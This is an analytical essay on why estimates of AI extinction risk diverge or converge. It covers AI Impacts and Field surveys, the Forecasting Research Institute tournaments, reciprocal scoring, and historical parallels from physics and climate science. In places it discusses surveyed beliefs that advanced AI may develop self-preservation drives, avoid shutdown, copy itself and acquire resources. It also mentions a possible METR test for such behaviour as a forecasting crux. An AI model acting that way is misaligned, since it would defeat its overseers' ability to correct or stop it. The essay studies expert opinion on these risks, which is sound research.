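This explanation is plausible, but the published averages don't test it. People may instead have found the appeal to experts weak. The answers of people who started below 5% would best distinguish the two explanations. An anchor should pull them up and everyone else down, which would narrow the spread, while a weak argument would give them no reason to move up. For example, if two people at 40% and 1% each moved halfway to 5%, they would end at 22.5% and 3%, and the gap between them would halve. AI Impacts has made the answers available,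 so an analyst could check, although only a small share of the participants saw this argument.

Even a clear pull towards 5% might not be anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's sense, because experts' opinions are relevant to the question and a number from a wheel of fortune isn't. A member of the public who has never thought about AI risk can reasonably move towards the experts' median. But when experts move towards it, their answers to the next survey partly repeat the results of the last one. To measure this effect, a survey team could tell a random third of its respondents that the median in the 2023 survey was 5%, tell another third that the mean was 16%, and tell the rest nothing. Both figures are true, and any difference between the groups' answers would come from what they were told.

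### Shared world-views and who replies

Experts who have never seen one another's estimates may still agree because they learned to think about AI in the same way. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about 10% of the 1,090 he had invited. Most of the invitations went to people who had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Respondents rated how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk and how well they knew various technical terms.

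Field describes two clusters of beliefs. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off if they misbehave, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who see AI as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and they want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. The table shows average ratings by profession, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

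| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

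The clusters are less distinct than their labels make them seem. Field linked two beliefs if the correlation between them was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents could therefore hold beliefs from both clusters. The professions differ little on whether AI systems will develop self-preservation drives, but a lot on whether people could switch off a misbehaving system.

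The least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. Among all respondents, 63% had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown. (In the abstract, Field reports that only 21% had heard of it, but this conflicts with the 37% who knew at least a little about it.) Field concludes that better communication should begin with such concepts.

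But the survey can't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read the literature that uses these terms. Some of the terms are also obscure. Even in machine learning, 43% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in the theory of how systems learn from data.

If courses in AI safety became common, more researchers would learn the same concepts and perhaps the same expectations, and their estimates could become more similar. Some would learn sound arguments they had not heard before, while others might adopt the conclusion along with the vocabulary. In Field's sample, most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so their low ratings for "overstated" may partly reflect a shared education.

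The safety researchers' ratings also show how much a few people can affect the measured spread. Their averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. By a rough calculation, differences between the professions account for a little under a fifth of the total variance on whether people overstate catastrophic risks, mostly because of these seven. If they hadn't replied, the standard deviation would have been about 8% smaller, even though nobody's opinion would have changed.

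Selection was much stronger at the Harvard event in March 2026. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 93% of the matched participants agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier surveys, 70% of American voters (2023) and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates (2024) agreed with the same statement. Opinion may have changed since then, but people who choose to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are surely more worried than average. A survey of this audience alone would have found close agreement on the priority question even before the talk.

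At the event, Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. The moderator, Greg Kestin, then raised objections in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin also wrote the study. How much people changed their views depended on how familiar they already were with the arguments.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
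|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers changed their estimates most, as the least accurate people did in the experiment by Becker and colleagues. If people who know the arguments better are also more accurate, this pattern is a good sign. But experts may also have changed less because they have defended their views for years. The newcomers had just heard a persuasive speaker, and the survey had no comparison group that heard a sceptic instead.

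Over the evening, the share of people who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, so answers clustered more tightly at the top of the scale. The familiarity groups had started with similar estimates of the probability of catastrophe, but afterwards the less familiar people tended to give higher estimates than the experts. The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%, although the event had offered arguments rather than new experiments.

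### Changes to the question

Changing the answer format can affect the spread of estimates more than any discussion does. In the public survey that accompanied the 2022 forecasting tournament, switching from percentages to "1 in X" lowered the median estimate for extinction from any cause from 5% to about 1 in 15 million. Estimates for extinction from AI fell about as drastically.

Such a change in format could bring a panel's estimates closer together in percentage points but spread them further apart in log-odds. Suppose three people who had said 1%, 5% and 20% answer in the new format with 1 in 100 million, 1 in 15 million and 1 in 1,000. The range falls from 19 percentage points to about 0.1, but in log-odds it grows from 3.2 to 11.5.

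An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, commented on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the format probably affected participants less than it affected the public. The employee gave this as a personal view, reasoning that most of the experts had already thought their views through and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems reasonable, but it does not come from a test on those two groups.

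The format of a survey question can change the estimates people give. In its test of arguments, AI Impacts found that people gave substantially lower starting estimates when they chose from a set of ranges than when they typed a number or used a slider. The options included "less than 1%" and "1% to 5%", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable. Ranges also hide disagreement, because people with estimates of 6% and 24% would both choose "5% to 25%" and be recorded as giving the same answer.

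Experts' forecasts of dates depend on wording too. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2042, but they didn't give a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation until 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at the same time or very soon after. If a future survey asked only about tasks, its answers would be much less spread out than the combined answers from 2024, even if researchers' views hadn't changed, because the data would no longer include the 56-year gap between the two wordings.

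The corrected question on the LEAP panel shows a less obvious change. Members predicted what share of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the best match to reality, but the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported their average answer as a probability.

A predicted share of votes isn't a probability. An election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. Likewise, two LEAP members who expect 30% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario would both answer 30%, even if one was almost certain of that figure and the other barely leaned towards it.

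Asking experts to predict other people's votes can also bring their answers closer together. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%. Both think that 80% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario if progress was rapid, and that 5% would choose it otherwise. If each reports the average share of the panel they expect to choose the rapid scenario, the first answers 72.5% and the second 12.5%. Their answers differ by 60 points, although their probabilities for rapid progress still differ by 80.

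## What happened when forecasters who disagreed about AI risk were made to argue?

Forecasters who disagreed about AI risk mostly kept their estimates, even after months of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute brought such forecasters together twice, in a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller project in 2023. In the tournament, the gap between the two groups' medians halved in percentage points but shrank much less in log-odds. In the later project, the two sides' final estimates still differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

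### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty were experts, including 32 on AI, and the other 89 were superforecasters. The institute hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce estimates both groups could accept.

The organisers spent about six months on definitions. A catastrophe meant that at least 10% of the world's population died within five years. Extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000, so a disaster that left 4,000 people alive on remote islands would count. An AI takeover without mass deaths didn't count, as in LEAP's later question.

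In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), the institute's research director describes four stages. Participants first gave their estimates privately. They then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their estimates throughout and had to explain them, which produced more than five million words. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash.

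The table gives the medians for 2100. The expert figures for AI and nuclear war come from specialists in those fields.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, first stage | 0.5% | 6% | 12 |
| Extinction from AI, final stage | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
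| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2 |

The two groups agreed about natural causes, for which both could start from the geological record. Experts therefore don't give higher estimates for every rare event. The groups disagreed most about events that have never happened.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) describes the overall result as "minimal convergence of beliefs". Extinction from AI was one of the few questions on which the experts and superforecasters moved closer. The gap between their medians roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but in log-odds it fell by only about 18%. The experts' odds were about 13 times the superforecasters' at the start and still 8 times as high at the end.

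The superforecasters' median fell slightly, away from the experts' higher median, so the gap narrowed only because the experts' median fell more. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion might explain the experts' fall, but so might the growing attention to AI safety in the news at the time. The narrowing was statistically significant if the forecasts are treated as independent, which they were not, because the forecasters had argued in teams for months.

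The experts' median could also have fallen without anyone changing their mind, if the most worried experts were more likely to drop out. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Nothing shows that the most worried experts left more often, but a comparison of medians can't rule it out unless both medians come from the same people.

### Paying people to predict one another

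For questions about events after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's answers. Participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain why rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers might encourage accuracy. If you expect the others to work hard and have no particular bias, your best prediction of their answers is your own best estimate of the truth. But the paper also shows how this could go wrong. In its example, three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three give the same answer, nobody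 gains by switching alone, so the organiser could see perfect agreement on any of these numbers.

The proposed remedy is to include a forecaster known to be conscientious. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, they have to do it too. This prevents lazy agreement but not shared error. Suppose the standard model is wrong, and careful work with it gives 200 million when the right answer is 500 million. All three would work hard, write 200 million and collect the prize. If Anna found the flaw, she would lose money by correcting her answer unless she expected the others to find it too.

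Karger and colleagues recognise this last problem and suggest large teams. If each member of a team of 50 has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. That calculation fails if they all miss it for the same reason, such as learning the subject from the same few books. The paper's formal model also assumes that each forecaster's information is independent and centred on the truth, which rules out shared error.

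The experimental support for reciprocal scoring comes from questions whose outcomes would soon be known. In June 2021, the team asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. People scored on how closely they matched a panel of superforecasters did about as well as people scored against the actual results, though slightly worse on a second measure that used the whole range of values each person gave. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for an accuracy prize, so anyone predicting the panel was indirectly predicting the actual results. In the tournament, by contrast, nobody could win a prize for accurate forecasts about 2100.

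In another study by Karger and colleagues, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. Their answers converged. Forecasters with the same kind of incentive therefore sometimes move closer together, which makes the persistent gap over AI more interesting.

But the tournament asked participants for their own beliefs separately from their predictions of others' answers, so the gap doesn't prove that they resisted a financial incentive to agree. A superforecaster could put extinction from AI at 0.4%, predict that the experts would say 3%, score well and never change her own estimate. The prizes did give everyone a reason to find out what the other side thought. If the groups had disagreed mainly because they hadn't encountered each other's views, months of learning about them should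 have closed much more of the gap.

The result also limits how much the groups could have copied each other. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, and in the last stage everyone could see other teams' numbers. The superforecasters still ended below 0.4%. However, people could have copied others within their own group.

The people who best predicted others' answers gave low estimates of extinction risk, but their success may reflect familiarity with other forecasters as much as insight. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. The superforecasters scored better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another.

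### Eight weeks between sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It chose 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as a leading danger. Because the institute picked people who disagreed strongly, the gap between the two groups doesn't measure how divided either profession is.

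During the eight-week project, participants read, wrote and talked on video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The main question was about existential catastrophe, which included both extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
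| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Even the fall from 25% to 20% was partly due to outside events. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

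The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts for 2100. None of the cruxes accounted for most of the gap. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by 5%.

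Some of the possible changes behind that average are large. According to Rodriguez and Harris, the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Because the finding is so unlikely, this tenfold rise adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point to their expected estimate.

The two sides can also disagree about how much the gap between them will close, even if they agree on what each result would mean. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk at 25% and the chance of the finding at 40%, and would move to 34% if it appeared and 19% if it didn't. The sceptic is almost sure it won't appear, and so expects the expert to come down to 19%, which would shrink the gap by nearly a quarter. The expert expects the gap to stay almost the same on average, because the possible rise and fall in her estimate balance out when weighted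 by their probabilities.

One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks participants would probably treat such a change as a sign of new information, rather than follow it because of social pressure. That would be reasonable for each of them, but their revised estimates would no longer be independent.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the next 1,000 years than for the period to 2100. The concerned group's odds of existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 200 times the sceptics', but its odds of severe harm within 1,000 years were only about 1.6 times as high. Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about when AI will become dangerous, rather than whether it will. That is probably part of the explanation, but the longer question also covered more outcomes, including the loss of half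 the world's population and a large fall in human wellbeing. A sceptic who thinks killing everyone would be extremely hard could give this broader set 30% and still think extinction very unlikely at any date. The institute would have to ask about the same outcomes for both periods to separate the two explanations.

### What happened to the short-term forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst of the tournament's groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and these experts did far better than members of the public, but individual participants didn't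 beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
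| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The four results aren't independent, because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. Counted as a single surprise, they are only two to four times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65.

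The superforecasters were closer than the experts on green technology. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, and they were right about AI and wrong about hydrogen. Whom to trust on AI therefore depends on whether the experts' success there shows an understanding of the field or a general optimism about technology.

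None of this settles the dispute about extinction. For every risk, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their long-term estimates. With about 169 people, chance alone would often produce a correlation of up to 0.15 in either direction, so a strong relationship would probably have shown up. A weaker one might not have, because 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15.

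The result also weakens the case for using reciprocal scores to choose whom to believe, because people with good records of forecasting real outcomes didn't give especially low or high estimates of extinction risk.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Poor engagement could explain much of the 2022 result. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey met nobody in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small share of the participants. He thought the tournament spread discussion too thinly over 59 questions and should have given most of the time to a few central disagreements. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. Another participant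 recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion.

The debates also varied in quality. Karger describes an expert who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. Neither gave the other a reason to think differently about AI, and they made no progress.

The 2023 project addresses part of this criticism. Its participants discussed one subject for much longer and could summarise each other's arguments well, but they converged even less. Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 50 to 100 did not. Still, the group had only 22 people, and the concerned side put in less than half as many hours as the sceptics.

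The sceptics named a test result that would raise their estimate tenfold, which suggests they weren't simply stubborn, though they might not update that much if the result came in. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute went back to a few tournament forecasters, who mostly kept their estimates. On the forecasting site Metaculus, by contrast, the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% to 15% in about a year. Alexander suggests a reason other than stubbornness. Most tournament participants already expected human-level AI by 2100, so learning that it might come sooner needn't have changed their view of how dangerous it would be.

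A survey after the tournament partly supports him. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225% and the experts' was 2%, about nine times as high. When both groups assumed that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%, so the experts' was still six times as high. When they assumed that AI would make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year, the medians were 1% and 3%. Agreement about the arrival of powerful AI would therefore remove between about a sixth and a half of the gap in log-odds, depending on what "powerful" means. Only 23 experts answered, so these fractions are rough.

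If one side had weaker arguments, its members should have moved more than the others. In the tournament, the experts' median fell a lot and the superforecasters' fell slightly, which favours the arguments for low risk, but news and drop-out could also have caused the experts' fall. In the 2023 project, the concerned group's median moved 0.29 units in log-odds towards the sceptics', and the sceptics' moved 0.18 towards the concerned group's, so neither side clearly won. A fairer test would give both sets of arguments to capable people with no prior opinion, because participants who had already spent years on one side were poor judges of which arguments were stronger.

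Different starting assumptions explain more of what happened. The sceptics in the 2023 project tended to begin from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. 80,000 Hours, in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, adds that the sceptics saw the world as more resilient. These assumptions apply to more than AI, which fits the tournament's finding that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others.

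With starting points like these, good discussion needn't produce agreement, because evidence that both sides interpret the same way doesn't change the gap between them in log-odds. Little of the evidence available before 2030 bears on their disagreement. The two sides made fairly similar short-term forecasts, so most short-term results will surprise both or neither. It was therefore not irrational for either side to keep its view, but that doesn't show that either side is right.

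Selection affects both groups. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts had probably heard more arguments for high risk than others in their professions. But Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts didn't take part because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks. Three superforecasters declined because they didn't think the risks were real. If the most extreme people on each side stayed away, the full disagreement is wider than the gap between the tournament's medians.

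The Forecasting Research Institute has since turned to other designs. LEAP, which it plans to run for three years, collects estimates but doesn't repeat the debate. Morris and colleagues listed another round of the tournament among the institute's plans for future research.

The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the result will favor the experts' forecast nine to one on a question about the arrival of powerful AI, but readers will still have to decide how much that bears on whether such systems would kill people.

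## Where the answer later became known, did narrowing track the truth?

Narrowing has tracked the truth in some fields but not in others. Physicists' measurements of the speed of light converged twice in the mid-twentieth century, first on a wrong value and then on the right one.

Estimates in such fields can narrow in two ways. Different teams' answers can move closer together, as in a survey, or one team can state a smaller margin of error around its own answer. A smaller margin means less uncertainty within one team rather than less spread between teams, but it raises the same problem, because a team can shrink its margin without getting closer to the truth.

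### The speed of light, wrong and then right

*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac 2022) follows the measurements of the speed of light from 1935 to 1950. The last column of the table compares each with 299,792.458 km/s, the value physicists fixed in 1983 by redefining the metre.

| Measurement | Result (km/s) | Stated error | Distance from the modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | ±6 | −18.5 |
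| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 | ±15 | −21.5 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 | ±10 | −21.5 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 | ±14 | −16.5 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 | ±9 | +0.5 |
| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 | ±2 | +3.5 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 | ±2.4 | −0.1 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 | ±0.25 | +0.2 |

The first four results lie within 5 km/s of one another, and all are at least 16 km/s too low. Their agreement is suspiciously close, because independent errors as large as the teams stated would produce results this close together only about once in 90 attempts.

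Raymond Birge, a Berkeley physicist who compiled recommended values for the physical constants, combined eight results into an estimate of 299,776 km/s for the speed of light, with an error of 4 km/s either way. The modern value is about 16 km/s higher, a gap four times the error he stated. Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, describe how Birge looked back on this in 1957. He had thought it very unlikely that six investigators using four quite different methods would all make errors in the same direction and of similar size.

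His explanation came from a colleague, Ernest Lawrence. A new precision experiment usually has faults that put its first results far from the accepted value. The investigator looks for faults until the result is close to the accepted value, and then stops. Suppose the accepted value is 299,776 km/s and a new apparatus first gives 299,812. The team finds one fault that added 20 km/s and another that added 15, corrects the result to 299,777, and publishes. A third fault, which lowers the result by 15 km/s, goes unfound because the team has stopped looking. Using different methods doesn't prevent this if every team knows the same accepted value.

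Birge's judgement made the agreement look firmer than it was. He divided the nearly 3,000 observations from the 1935 experiment into a tight "good" group and a scattered "bad" group, and based his error of 6 km/s on the good group alone. According to Isaac, the full set gives an error of 13.3 km/s. The modern value differs from the 1935 result by less than one and a half times that error, which is not unusual.

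The recommended value also got worse with more research. In 1929, Birge recommended 299,796 km/s with a margin of error of 4 km/s, and that was only 3.5 km/s too high. Twelve years later, he gave the same margin for a figure that was more than 16 km/s too low.

People who needed the number for a practical purpose helped to correct it. During the Second World War, British engineers guided bombers by radar and calculated an aircraft's distance from the time a signal took to travel. The official speed of light gave systematically wrong distances, and a speed of 299,787.6 km/s removed most of the discrepancy. (An error of 16.5 km/s in the speed makes a distance of 300 km wrong by about 16 metres.)

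Carl Aslakson had the same problem in the United States when he compared radar distances with ground surveys. He checked his devices and calculations first and questioned the speed of light only as a last resort. After arriving at 299,792.4 km/s, he learned that Mary Jane Camplair had independently analysed the discrepancy for the Army Map Service, and that her correction implied 299,792.3 km/s.

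From then on, the measurements narrowed around the right value. In 1957, an international scientific union adopted 299,792.5 km/s with a margin of error of 0.4 km/s, a tenth of Birge's. The value fixed in 1983 differs from the 1957 figure by less than 0.05 km/s.

### How often physicists' error bars failed

Physicists have made this kind of mistake with many other constants. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined past measurements and recommended values and found that physicists consistently understated their errors. They calculated a "surprise index", the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the earlier value. If the reported errors were right and followed a bell curve, this share would be about 2%.

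The actual share was much higher. According to a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the paper's figures were 7% for 306 estimates of particle properties, and between 7% and 57% for seven other sets of measurements, with a median of 14%. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) summarises the range as roughly 10% to 40%. If errors follow a bell curve, a surprise index of 14% means that the errors were typically about 1.6 times as large as physicists stated, and an index of 57% means that they were about four times as large.

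A reader of the blog suggested that journals might prefer surprising results, which would make error bars look worse than they are. The reply was that almost all studies in this kind of physics get published. That answers the objection about journals, but experimenters may still choose which of their own data to report.

In one of Henrion and Fischhoff's examples, Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron in 1912 and was off by 0.6%, or three of his stated standard deviations. He had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air, and the error went undetected for about 15 years. Anyone who repeated his experiment with the same viscosity value would have made the same error.

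Another example is the measurement of how far certain particles violate a symmetry of nature. Six measurements before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. When Henrion and Fischhoff wrote, nobody had found a fault in the earlier experiments that explained the difference.

Laboratories can also disagree too much. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, observed that results from two laboratories almost always differed by a large multiple of their stated errors. Readers can at least tell from a gap that large that somebody has overlooked a source of error. If each laboratory adjusts its apparatus until its results match the others, readers lose that warning even though the error may remain.

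### Learning in the wrong direction

Climate policy researchers use the term "negative learning" for cases in which new technical information moves scientists' beliefs away from the right answer over time, while their confidence may grow. The change in Birge's recommended value from 1929 to 1941 is a small example. Research on the ozone layer is another, and it affected governments.

In the 1970s, chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. By 1984, their models had become less alarming and predicted that emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually destroy only 2% to 4% of total ozone. The estimate was lower partly because emissions had fallen, but also because in the newer models ozone was less sensitive to the gases. Nobody had yet observed a loss in total ozone, and many governments decided to wait for more research.

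In 1985, British scientists reported severe springtime losses of ozone over Antarctica. Models of ozone depletion had generally left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles, which turned out to cause most of the Antarctic loss. Ozone losses at middle latitudes were also larger than the models had predicted. *Learning about ozone depletion* (Crutzen and Oppenheimer, 2008) concludes that scientific learning can mislead policymakers, particularly when scientists combine limited observations with simplified models of a complex system.

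Negative learning can happen even when everyone reasons well. Suppose doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 3°C. A scientist starts with the correct estimate and a standard error of 1.5°C. Her model leaves out a kind of air pollution that temporarily hides 30% of the warming, so each new set of data seems to point to 2.1°C, with a standard error of 1°C.

After four sets of data, she uses Bayes' rule and estimates 2.2°C, with a standard error of about 0.5. After sixteen, her estimate is 2.1°C, with a standard error of about 0.25. The true value was at the centre of her initial range but is now more than three standard errors from her estimate. If a hundred colleagues used the same model and data, their estimates would also converge on 2.1°C.

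### Four decades of one climate range

The quantity in that example is called climate sensitivity, and scientists' actual estimates of it hardly narrowed for forty years. In 1979, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences led by Jule Charney put it between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The panel relied mainly on two groups of climate models, one giving about 2°C and the other about 4°C, and allowed roughly half a degree below the lower figure and above the higher one.

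The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, kept the range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C in its reports of 1990, 1995 and 2001. It raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and put it back to 1.5°C in 2013. In 2021, it narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued in 1998 that Charney's range had become an anchor. The models had changed a great deal since 1979, and so had the meaning of the range, which sometimes described differences between models and sometimes experts' judgement about the real climate. The numbers stayed the same, they argued, partly because a stable range helped scientists and policymakers work together. If they are right, the reports of the 1990s added little support to the range, because scientists might have kept it whatever the new research showed.

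The 2021 range has better support. The IPCC drew on several lines of evidence, including the physics of clouds and other processes, the warming measured since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. These can be wrong for different reasons. A mistake about how clouds respond to warming wouldn't change the chemical traces from which scientists estimate temperatures in the last ice age. The IPCC also didn't simply adopt the newest climate models' range of 1.8°C to 5.6°C.

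The range for climate sensitivity halved from 3 degrees wide to 1.5. Averaging four equally good, independent sources halves the standard error of a single source. But in the shared-error model, no number of equally good sources can halve it if the correlation between their errors is 0.25 or more. The comparison with climate sensitivity is only rough, partly because the reports didn't all attach the same probability to their ranges.

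One of these lines of evidence, the warming measured so far, seems to have misled scientists for a while. Several studies of it pointed to a low sensitivity, so the IPCC lowered its range again in 2013. Researchers later found that the oceans had warmed in an uneven pattern that probably held back global warming temporarily. The other lines of evidence helped keep scientists from settling on the low estimates, a check that the scientist with the incomplete model didn't have.

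Nobody can yet check the 2021 range against the true value. Some climate scientists, including James Hansen, argue for a sensitivity well above 4°C. The scientists assessing sensitivity in 2021 also knew that 3°C had been the central estimate in 1979, so their judgement can't have been completely independent of it. Even if 3°C turns out to be about right, van der Sluijs's criticism would still be a reason not to have counted each repetition of the range as new evidence.

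### Forecasters who see their results

People who rarely learn how their forecasts turned out tend to state ranges that are too narrow. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that when researchers ask people for ranges that should miss the truth 2% of the time, the ranges typically miss it 20% to 45% of the time. This applies to experts as well as the public.

Weather forecasters are much better calibrated, probably because they forecast many similar events and see the results within a day or so. But quick results don't guarantee good forecasts. Financial analysts also soon learn what companies earn, yet they substantially overestimate earnings growth. They may have reasons to be optimistic that weather forecasters don't.

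American energy forecasts show that a panel can become more accurate but stay just as overconfident. In 1983, 1985 and 1987, the US Department of Energy published projections of 1990 energy demand by type of fuel and use, each with a lower and an upper value. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe an analysis of nearly 400 of these projections. The analysis assumed that the ranges were meant to include the true value about 68% of the time.

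The 1987 projections were generally closer to the truth than those of 1983, and their ranges were narrower, so in this sense the narrowing did track the truth. But in the analysis, errors measured against the stated ranges followed the same pattern whatever year the forecast came from. In the model that fitted these errors best, almost half of the outcomes were more than two stated standard deviations from the forecast, compared with 5% for a bell curve. For example, if a forecaster's typical error falls from 12% to 6% while her stated error falls from 4% to 2%, her forecasts of energy demand have improved, but she is as overconfident as before because her typical error is still three times her stated error.

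### Scoring experts before trusting them

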